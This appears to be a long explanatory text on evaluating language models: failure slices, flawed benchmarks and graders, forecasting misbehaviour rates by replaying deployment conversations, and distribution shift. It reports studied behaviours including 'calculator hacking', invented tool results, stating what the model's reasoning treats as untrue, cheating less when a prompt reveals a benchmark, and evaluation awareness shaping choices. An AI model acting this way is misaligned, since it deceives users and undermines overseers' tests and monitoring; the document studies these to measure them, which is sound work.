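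SemSlicer uses a language model to find the texts that match a concept. The user names the concept, and the tool turns it into a yes-or-no question such as "Is the text related to Muslims?" It can also add a few examples labeled by a stronger model. A cheaper model then answers the question for every text in the data set. This cost about $1.70 for 6,000 texts, compared with an estimated $432 for paid human annotators.

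Yang and colleagues tested SemSlicer on 26 slices whose members were already known. Its best fully automatic version averaged an F1 score of 72%, so it made many mistakes. It still identified all seven slices on which a model did significantly worse than average, with one false alarm.

The method can work despite labelling mistakes because stray items usually make a weak slice look better than it is. If a model scores 60% on a concept and 90% elsewhere, and 30% of the items in the slice don't belong there, the measured accuracy is 69%, so the gap shrinks from 30 points to 21. Missing items are a bigger risk. The one false alarm concerned hate speech about gay people, where the model scored 71% on the full slice but 64% on the texts that SemSlicer selected. This resembles the subletting problem, although SemSlicer wasn't looking for errors.

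Collecting the whole slice can also show that the description needs to change. One researcher asked for texts about gender and got many that only contained words like "she". The researcher realised they wanted texts about power imbalance, revised the description, and agreed with most of the new selection. An evaluator who revises a description needs to test the new version on data that didn't prompt the revision.

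*GH-ESD* also checks whether errors become more common as inputs fit the description more strongly. If a model really has trouble counting days to a deadline, it should usually do worse on questions with three deadlines than on those with one.

### Wrong grading

Errors in a benchmark matter most when a model is good. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have a wrong reference answer, and a model gets 98% of the others right. It will have about 19 real failures and up to 30 false ones. Up to about 60% of its apparent failures would then be false, even though only 3% of the questions are flawed. If the wrong reference answers all come from one outdated law textbook, the false failures will even form a coherent group.

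In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent failures on six physics benchmarks. For three of these benchmarks, which draw on existing exercises and exams, the reviewers examined 152 cases and found only four real model errors. The other 148 came from flawed questions, wrong reference answers or faulty grading. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit.

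After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, rose from 47% to 79%. This may slightly overstate the improvement, because for most of the benchmarks reviewers looked only at questions where every attempt had failed. They would have missed flawed questions on which the model got undeserved credit.

Programming benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI stopped using one called SWE-bench Verified after auditing a group of tasks that models often failed. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that at least 59% of the audited tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks were broken too.

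Three of the four main flaws in SWE-Bench Pro can make a good solution fail: overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions. The fourth, tests that check too little, can hide a failure region by letting incomplete solutions pass, so a reviewer should look at some passes as well as the failures. OpenAI first used an automatic filter, which flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. Five software engineers then reviewed each flagged task, judging the task itself before reading the automatic analysis.

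Statistics can help reviewers decide which items to check. If strong models fail an item that weak models pass, the reference answer may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the psychometric theory behind BenchMIRT to flag suspect items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. A person still has to check each flagged item, because a difficult question with a correct reference answer could also show an unusual pattern.

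#### Grader bias

A grader model can create a false region if it makes more mistakes on one slice than on another. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly in both English and Spanish. The grader accepts 98% of the correct answers in English but only 80% of those in Spanish. In both languages, it also accepts 10% of the wrong answers. The graded scores are

$$\text{English: } 0.9 \times 98\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 89.2\%$$

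$$\text{Spanish: } 0.9 \times 80\% + 0.1 \times 10\% = 73\%$$

Spanish now looks like a failure region, and a larger test would only make the false gap look more certain. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects the score using the grader's sensitivity (the share of correct answers it accepts) and specificity (the share of wrong answers it rejects):

$$\text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{graded score} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

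For Spanish, this gives (0.73 + 0.9 − 1)/(0.8 + 0.9 − 1), or 90%. The evaluator has to estimate the two rates from answers that people have also graded, including enough in Spanish. Applying the English rates to Spanish would put it at about 72%, compared with 90% for English, so the false gap would remain. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) similarly warns that a correction that suits one model's answers may not suit another's.

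A grader can have this kind of bias even when its overall agreement with people is high. In Arawjo's simulations with five-point scores, the risk of a false difference was highest when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers often call "almost perfect". One likely reason is that a precise grader with a small, consistent bias produces a false difference with little noise around it. Arawjo recommends having people grade at least 30 randomly chosen items in each group and correcting for the grader's errors however high the agreement is.

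This is still necessary with a stronger grader or several graders. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger graders were less biased but still changed some verdicts when the order of the answers changed. Graders from different model families also tended to make the same mistakes when they shared a prompt, so a majority vote helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent.

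The evaluator can sometimes check what happened instead of relying on a grader. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) tested whether AI agents would carry out a harmful instruction in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. In one group of tests, a grader model judged that three models had carried out the instruction in 73% to 100% of runs. The sandbox's records showed that they had never done so and had only described the action.

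The grader also made the opposite mistake. In another group of tests, it reported that Claude Sonnet 4.6 never carried out the instruction, but the records showed that the model did so in 9 of 30 runs. An evaluator relying on the grader would have seen a serious weakness that didn't exist in the first group and missed a real one in the second.

### Lack of transfer

A suspected region may disappear when the evaluator changes the embedding. FailureScope's main method groups tasks by which models fail them. Saban took 2,664 tasks from six benchmarks and kept the 1,253 that at least one of four recent models had failed. Each task's embedding combined the meaning of its text with the pass-or-fail results of 18 models. As Saban changed their relative weight, the number of clusters ranged from 8 to 25 and the share of unclustered tasks from 3% to 45%.

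The clusters were very stable when Saban repeatedly resampled the tasks, with an average agreement of 0.99 out of 1. But that test kept the same embedding, so it doesn't show that the clusters would also appear under a different one. A written description makes a region less dependent on the embedding, because the evaluator can then collect every matching item and measure the model's accuracy on them directly. A cluster that appears under only one embedding, and that nobody can describe, is weak evidence of a real failure region.

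Rewording the failed questions tests whether the model struggles with the topic or only with how the questions are phrased. Suppose the model fails 12 questions that ask for the last day "within 14 days of service", but gets them right when the phrase is changed to "14 days after the letter arrives". The failures are real, but they concern a legal phrase rather than deadlines in general. For checks like this, Saban generated 105 altered tasks, mostly by rephrasing a question, swapping its names or numbers, or reordering it and adding distractions.

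Saban also tested whether failures carry over between models. The method left out one model, rebuilt the clusters from the others and predicted which clusters the omitted model would mostly fail. The measure was AUC, the probability that a cluster the model fails gets a higher predicted risk than one it passes. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect prediction.

Copying the results of the most similar model gave an average AUC of 0.88, while a majority vote of the other models gave 0.74. Using the five most similar models gave an average of 0.84, but scores for individual models ranged from 0.51 for Yi-34B, no better than guessing, to 1.00 for GPT-4o mini. Saban attributes the low scores to missing data for the older open models. The left-out models were about as capable as the others, so the results may not apply to a much stronger model.

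A bigger problem is that many of the shared failures may be false. The four recent models all failed the same 356 of 500 questions (71%) from MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options. If they had guessed independently, all four would have failed only about 32% of the questions. They also all failed the same 453 of 500 programming tasks from MBPP. A fault in how the tasks were presented or graded is more likely to explain these results than a lack of ability. These 809 tasks make up 65% of those used to build the clusters.

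If a grader wrongly fails several models on the same tasks, each model's results will predict the others' very well. So when a failure region appears in every model, the questions and the grading need a closer look. Testing other models helps to show how widespread a weakness is, but a region doesn't have to appear in other models to be confirmed, since it may come from one model's training.

### From a suspected region to a confirmed one

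Suppose the tenants' advice service suspects that its model is bad at counting days to a deadline. It could test this as follows:

1. Write down the description, the comparison group and the margin before collecting new data. Here, the claim is that accuracy is at least 10 points lower on questions that require counting days than on other tenancy questions.
2. Collect new questions of both kinds without looking at the model's answers. They should cover the whole description, with varied wording and some easy cases. The service collects 200 of each.
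3. Check the grading. Someone who hasn't seen the grades marks a random sample of answers from both groups, including passes and failures. The service repairs or removes flawed questions by the same rule in both groups, and corrects for grader bias in each group separately.
4. Calculate the gap and its confidence interval. If the model scores 70% on deadlines and 90% on the other questions, the gap is 20 points and the 95% interval is about 12 to 28. All of it is above the margin, so the service can treat the region as confirmed. With only 50 questions of each kind, the interval would be about 5 to 35, and the service would need more data. If it is testing several suspected regions, it should also correct for that.
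5. Reword a sample of the questions and run them several times. If the model fails only with one phrase, the service narrows the description and goes back to step 2 with new questions.

The service still won't know why the model fails. To test a suspected cause, it can change only the part of the question related to that cause. For example, it could supply a calendar with the days already numbered. If the model then gives the right deadline, it was probably miscounting the days. If it still fails, it may be misreading the rule about when the period starts.

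## Can failure rates be forecast before release?

The tenants' advice service now knows that its model gets 30% of deadline questions wrong, but not how many tenants will get a wrong date. If the model were already in use, the service could grade a random sample of conversations to estimate the failure's prevalence, meaning how often it occurs in real use, for example per 100,000 replies. Before release, there are no conversations to sample.

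OpenAI gets round this by putting the new model into conversations that users had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest, including the current model's reply.
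2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Run an automated audit over the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grader model's instructions, and count how often each kind occurs. The share of replies that contain it is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

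If 20 of 200,000 new replies misstate what a tool returned, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. This rate directly estimates how common the failure is, unlike the rate found in a search for failures, because nobody chose the conversations for their difficulty.

The new model writes only one reply in each conversation. Any earlier replies come from the old model, so the method could miss a failure that builds up over several turns, such as a model slowly giving in to a user's delusion. Williams and colleagues simulated more turns in early experiments, but this didn't noticeably improve the forecasts.

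The forecast also predicts how often the grader will flag a behaviour, which may differ from how often the behaviour occurs. Suppose it occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 10 of every 100,000 harmless replies. The forecast and the later check will then agree at about 15 per 100,000, even though the true rate is a third of that.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

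Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations were with the versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 that reason before answering. The researchers included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, coding agents and conversations with attached files, so the results apply to ordinary chat.

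They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the model emotionally. The other nine are mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The easiest forecast to check is whether a behaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with one of OpenAI's usual tests, a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. That test covers nine of the categories, which gives 27 cases over three changes of model. In 13 of them, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these 13 cases (92%) and the usual test in 7 (54%). Over all 27 cases, the simulation was right in 20 and the usual test in 16.

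Extremist content accounts for much of the gap. No model produced any on the usual test, so the test showed no change at any release, and Williams and colleagues counted all three cases as misses. In the other 10 cases, the simulation was right in 9 and the usual test in 7. Being unable to register a change is a real weakness in a test, but ten cases are too few to establish much about the other categories.

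Forecasting the rate itself is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts. A high correlation is limited evidence of forecasting skill here, because some behaviours are far more common than others in every release. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation's forecasts and 0.87 for forecasts that repeat GPT-5.2's rates.

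Six of the 20 categories show how much the forecasts varied in quality. The rates are per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking needless questions instead of doing the task | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
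| Stating as fact what its own reasoning treats as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, a model uses the web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. Its rate was forecast to fall sharply in GPT-5.4 but tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

#### The comparison with last release's rates

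Williams and colleagues publicly registered their hypotheses before looking at the results for GPT-5.4. The main one was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, that every rate would stay the same as in the last release. The results did not support it. The simulation was better in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average, with a p-value of 0.66.

Their score was the binomial negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a forecast makes the observed count less surprising. Per reply, it is

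$$-\big[\theta \ln p + (1-\theta)\ln(1-p)\big]$$

where $p$ is the forecast rate and $\theta$ the observed rate. For rare behaviours, the difference between the scores of a forecast $p$ and a rival forecast $b$ is roughly

$$\theta \ln\frac{b}{p} + p - b$$

For calculator hacking, with rates per 100,000, this gives 35.2 × ln(11.0/1.7) + 1.7 − 11.0, or about 56 points against the simulation. For extremism, where the observed rate was only 4.6, it gives about one point in the simulation's favour. Common behaviours therefore affect the result much more than rare ones.

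Three categories account for most of the difference between the simulation and repeating the old rates. By the paper's exact figures, the simulation lost about 100 points on facts that the model's own reasoning treated as untrue and 57 on calculator hacking, and gained 97 on tool results. It lost about 5 points across the other 17 categories combined. Because the result depends so heavily on three categories, the comparison also can't show that the simulation is worse.

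The simulation was more accurate than the old rates in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues emphasise the first group, since a developer most needs warning of large changes. But using the old rates amounts to forecasting no change, which is bound to do badly in the categories that changed most, and a developer doesn't know in advance which those will be.

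Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts were therefore blind, but a developer couldn't have used them to decide whether to release the model.

The researchers' second hypothesis was that the simulation would predict rates better than OpenAI's usual test. The p-value was 0.13 with the March forecasts and 0.006 with the April ones. After the researchers corrected an error that had made the usual test look worse, it was 0.047. They don't treat this as confirmation, because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes.

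### Changed inputs and imperfect replay

A forecast can go wrong because people use the new model differently from the old one, or because the replay differs from real use. Williams and colleagues separated these two errors by also replaying GPT-5.4 in its own conversations after release. Call the forecast rate from GPT-5.2's conversations $A$, the rate from replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations $B$, and the rate in real use $C$. Then

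$$\frac{A}{C} = \frac{A}{B} \times \frac{B}{C}$$

A gap between $A$ and $B$ comes from the change in conversations, since the model and the replay method are the same for both. A gap between $B$ and $C$ comes from imperfect replay, since the model and the kind of conversation are the same. Chance adds some noise to both gaps. The two errors can cancel. If $A$ is 12, $B$ is 24 and $C$ is 12, the forecast is exactly right even though each part is wrong by a factor of two.

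Imperfect replay caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, so the replay must account for a factor of at least eight. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their software generated replies differently from the live product, a problem they have since fixed. That would be encouraging, because a developer can repair its own software but can't control what people will ask. They also suggest replaying conversations from the most recent weeks, since failure rates can drift within a single release.

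Tools are a more lasting problem. A web search gives different results a month later, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the damage being forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI staff used a coding agent. The simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

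As a test of realism, another model was shown a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated sessions look real to a model of that kind, but weaker evidence about failure rates. A simulated file system could look convincing and still lack the occasional error that leads an agent to misbehave.

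The audit in step 3 has had only one successful test. When Williams and colleagues ran it on a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, it found calculator hacking, which OpenAI hadn't been tracking. But calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1, so this test doesn't show how well the audit finds rarer behaviours. For GPT-5.4, an audit of real conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. The researchers conclude that none occurred more often than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming the audit catches every behaviour that appears at least ten times in the sample.

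### Can outsiders make the same forecasts?

Only OpenAI has ChatGPT's private conversations. For everyone else, the closest substitute is WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) took about 100,000 of these conversations and had five newer OpenAI models rewrite the last reply in each. They then compared the results with private data on 19 categories.

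The old WildChat conversations were surprisingly useful. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues report that forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at a similar rate to real use, although no model in the original conversations had done it.

WildChat was much less reliable for comparing models. Forecasts based on it were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 64% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual forecasts could also be off by a factor of up to about 11, even within the range that contained 95% of them.

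Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error on the dishonesty categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. The error roughly tripled for replies that concealed uncertainty, presumably because the reply alone doesn't show that the model had doubts.

WildChat has few long tasks or tool calls, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain no more than two user messages. On the six categories most closely tied to agents, the average forecast error was about 37 times as large as on the others. A few huge misses probably account for most of that average, but an outside researcher would still have little reason to trust a WildChat forecast for a coding agent.

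Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to rank 15 models from four companies, with an OpenAI model judging which replies were misaligned. Eleven of the models also appear in a published ranking from Petri, Anthropic's tool for automated audits, and the two rankings agreed on 53 of the 55 possible pairs. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also matters in Petri's high-stakes scenarios. Alternatively, Sheahan and Carroll suggest, common faults such as poor judgement about when to refuse may largely determine Petri's overall scores too. They don't know which explanation is right. They also had no private data to check the rates for companies other than OpenAI.

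### When a model recognises a test

A forecast is also wrong if the model behaves differently because it recognises a test. Researchers call recognising a test "evaluation awareness". It may be explicit in the model's reasoning or reply, or detectable only by measuring the model's internal activity.

In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) reports a small experiment that gave Claude Fable 5.2 a tempting shortcut. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. A forecast based on the runs with that line would have underestimated cheating in the runs without it by a factor of almost five. The same line reduced cheating by the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the figures come from one environment.

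Replayed conversations should give fewer clues, because real users wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was a test. They also had monitors search the model's reasoning for statements that it was being tested for alignment, and for any thoughts about graders or oversight:

| Measure | Real use | Replay | Traditional tests |
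|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Reasoning considers graders or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

The traditional tests included coding tasks, mathematics problems and scenarios meant to tempt a model into scheming. Their format often made it obvious that they were tests, for example through exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. In many of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, people were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

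A model can recognise a test without thinking about it while working. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench coding task as a test, but it never mentioned an alignment test in its reasoning while working on them. The 26.8% figure comes from a group of 15 scheming tests. Nearly all of it is due to one test, which supplied more than half the samples and had a rate of 44%. Eight of the other 14 had a rate of zero.

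This check put GPT-5.2 back into its own conversations. In a real forecast, the earlier replies come from an older model, and a new model might detect that their style differs from its own. The low rates are therefore good evidence that the replay adds few clues, but they don't rule out clues from the older model's replies.

More recent models seem to act more often on a suspicion that they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found internal signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that information, readers can't correct the audit's results for the effect.

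A realistic replay still needs a grader that can detect what went wrong. In several of OpenAI's categories, the grader looks for evidence in the model's reasoning, for example that the model doubted a fact it then stated. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening. If a new model writes down less of its reasoning than the old one, its measured rate of dishonesty could fall even if it is no more honest. The check after release wouldn't reveal this, because it uses the same grader.

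### Failures too rare to sample

Replay works only for failures that are common enough to turn up in the sample. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, the chance of seeing it at least once in a million is

$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 1-e^{-0.1} \approx 9.5\%$$

So the developer would miss the failure about nine times out of ten. In a billion real conversations, it would occur about 100 times. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once before release, the developer would need to replay about 30 million conversations.

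If a sample of $n$ conversations contains no failures, the true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. For a million conversations, that means a rate below about one in 330,000, which still allows roughly 3,000 failures in a billion. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its own experiments at about one in 200,000 messages.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimated failure rate for the oversampling. Suppose 1% of conversations concern self-harm, and a developer replays a million of those and no others. If 50 replies are dangerous, the rate is 50 per million within the topic, and the topic contributes 0.5 per million to the overall rate. An ordinary sample would need 100 million conversations to include as many on the topic. But the developer has to know beforehand which topics are risky, and this sample would miss dangerous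 replies on other topics.

### Forecasting from near misses

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that haven't occurred in any test by measuring how close each test came to producing one.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in a thousand attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. If $D(x)$ is the distribution of replies to a request $x$, and $B(o)$ is 1 when a reply $o$ shows the behaviour and 0 when it doesn't, then

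$$p(x) = \mathbb{E}_{o \sim D(x)}[B(o)]$$

A model might refuse two requests when each is tried once, even if one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply and the other has a 1 in a billion chance. These elicitation probabilities show which request is more dangerous.

Most of the risk tends to come from the few requests most likely to fail. Let $Q(n)$ be the failure probability that only one request in $n$ exceeds, which is roughly the highest to expect among $n$ requests. With 1,000 test requests, an evaluator can estimate $Q(100)$ and $Q(1{,}000)$ but cannot measure $Q(100{,}000)$ directly.

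To extrapolate, Jones and colleagues first convert each probability to a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability gives a higher score. They then assume that, among the highest scores, the share of requests above a given level falls exponentially as the level rises. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of requests that score above $\psi$, this means

$$\ln S(\psi) = a\psi + b$$

where $a$ is negative. They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test. By definition, a share of $1/n$ lies above the level they want, so they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score:

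$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}$$

Turning the score back into a probability gives $Q(n)$. In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies $-\ln Q(n)$ by the same factor.

Suppose one request in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. The value of $-\ln Q(n)$ has fallen from 9.2 to 6.9, a factor of 0.75. If the pattern continues, the forecasts are:

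| Number of requests | $-\ln Q(n)$ | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.2 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.9 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 | 5.4% |

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family, which has an exponential tail. They justify this choice by analogy with how language models improve during training, so the main support for it is how well the forecasts work.

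Many small probabilities can add up to a large risk even if none of them is high. If each of $n$ requests gets one reply, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}\big(1-p(x_i)\big)$$

If each of 100,000 requests has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. Jones and colleagues forecast this combined risk, the highest failure probability of any single request, and the share of requests whose failure probability is above a chosen threshold.

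#### What the experiments found

In the main experiments, a Claude model wrote 100,000 requests for each of 19 pieces of dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues measured how likely four models from 2024 were to give one particular answer to each request. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They compared their method, which fits a line to the top ten scores, with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

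The extreme-value forecasts of the highest probability were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the baseline. They came within a factor of ten 72% of the time, so the other 28% were probably off by more than a factor of a thousand on average. The probabilities were mostly tiny, and the average error was less than two percentage points.

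The extreme-value method also underestimated the risk less often, 34% of the time compared with 72% for the baseline. Its advantage was largest in forecasting how many requests would exceed a threshold that no test request had reached. Those forecasts were typically off by a factor of about six, while the baseline's were off by a factor of several thousand.

The probability of one exact sentence is a poor measure of danger, since a model can give the same information in many different words. Jones and colleagues used it because they can calculate it directly from the model's word probabilities. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and checked whether a key term appeared anywhere in each reply. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any request would produce the term more than half the time. Checking for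 a key term is closer to measuring what a developer needs to know, but it takes much more computation.

In another set of experiments, which involved no attempt at misuse, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about actions such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, under 100,000 different sets of background instructions. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by 5 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had raised that probability above 50%, the errors were 14 points for the forecasts and 18 for the baseline. The advantage was small in these cases, where a developer would most need a forecast. A model's quiz answers may also be a poor guide to what it does when it can act.

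#### What the forecasts assume

The method assumes that test requests come from the same distribution as requests in real use. Jones and colleagues ensured this by drawing both from one pool. But real attackers learn from failed attempts and change their approach, which could raise the highest probabilities much faster than the line predicts.

The line also has to stay straight well beyond the data. The forecasts in the experiments covered at most a thousand times as many requests as the test, whereas going from 1,000 requests to a billion would be a millionfold extrapolation. Each forecast also depends on only ten scores, so one unusual request can change the slope. In the example above, if the measured probability at 1,000 requests had been 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for a million requests would have been about 15% instead of 5.4%.

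The requests counted in the misuse experiments are all attempts to get dangerous information, which most users never make. To forecast how often failures would occur across all conversations, a developer would also need to estimate how common these attempts are. If one conversation in 10,000 contains an attempt, then 100,000 attempts correspond to a billion conversations.

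## Why must evaluation continue after release?

A failure rate measured before release applies to one version of a model, with one set of tools, answering one mix of questions. A change in the mix alone can make the figure wrong. The uneven model scored 92% on most questions and 40% on a weak group that made up 5% of them, or 89.4% overall. If the weak group grows to 30% of the questions, accuracy becomes

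$$0.70 \times 92\% + 0.30 \times 40\% = 76.4\%$$

After release, the mix of inputs a model receives can come to differ from the mix it was trained or tested on, even if the model hasn't changed and does as well in each group as before. Researchers call this distribution shift. For the tenants' advice service, a wave of evictions could cause it by leading many more people to ask about deadlines.

### What can change?

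After release, a model may gain different users, or its existing users may change their habits. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which OpenAI had seen much less of a year earlier. Users also adapt to a model's faults, which can make the model look better than it is. If tenants who get wrong dates stop asking about deadlines, the overall failure rate falls, even though the model is still just as bad at counting days.

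A model can change while keeping the same name. For example, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in the year after it launched in ChatGPT. A developer can also edit the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that the parts around the model can drift too, such as the documents it retrieves, its tools and its refusal policy. If the service's legal database stops updating, the model may give a tenant the wrong answer by accurately quoting last year's rule.

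One way to tell these causes apart is to score each group of questions separately. If accuracy is still 92% and 40% within the groups but the overall score has dropped, the mix of questions has changed.

The other is to ask the same questions again. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, run a fixed prompt many times, record how often each answer appears, and compare the result with a stored baseline. One of their measures is the total variation distance:

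$$D = \frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

where $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the shares of answer $i$ before and after. Suppose the model used to answer "14 days" in 90% of runs and "28 days" in 10%, and now the shares are 70% and 30%. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2)/2, or 0.2, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no answers in common). Tenants can't be responsible for this change, because the question was the same. The cause must be in the model, its instructions or its tools.

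The distance doesn't show whether the change is bad. If the model's answer changed from 14 days to 28 because the law just did, the model has improved. The check also covers only the questions that someone chose to store.

### How much do real prompts change?

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured both how much prompts change and what the change does to a model. Their framework, LENS, uses the first message of English conversations in WildChat, the public collection from 2023 and 2024. They divided the prompts in three ways:

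- By time, into 12 periods.
- By user group, according to how early people joined and how often they used the service.
- By place, into nine regions such as California, Paris and Tokyo.

This gave 192 settings, each with one set of prompts for training and a different set for testing. For example, a model could be trained on prompts from the first three periods and tested on prompts from the sixth. Seegmiller and Preum trained three small base models on each of the 27 distinct training sets, for a total of 81 models.

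The clearest measure of shift was MAUVE, which sorts the embeddings of two sets of prompts into clusters and compares how common each cluster is in the two sets. Scores range from near 0, when the sets hardly overlap, to 1, when they look the same.

To measure the effect on performance, they compared each model with a rival that had learned from the same kind of prompts as the test. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o judged which answer was better. The table gives averages over the three base models:

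| What differed between training and test | MAUVE | Comparisons lost to the rival | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

The remaining comparisons were ties. Random samples of WildChat prompts had a MAUVE score of 0.96, so the prompts clearly differed in all three cases. Models also tended to lose more comparisons as their training data got older. One model trained on the first few periods lost 53% of its comparisons on prompts from several periods later.

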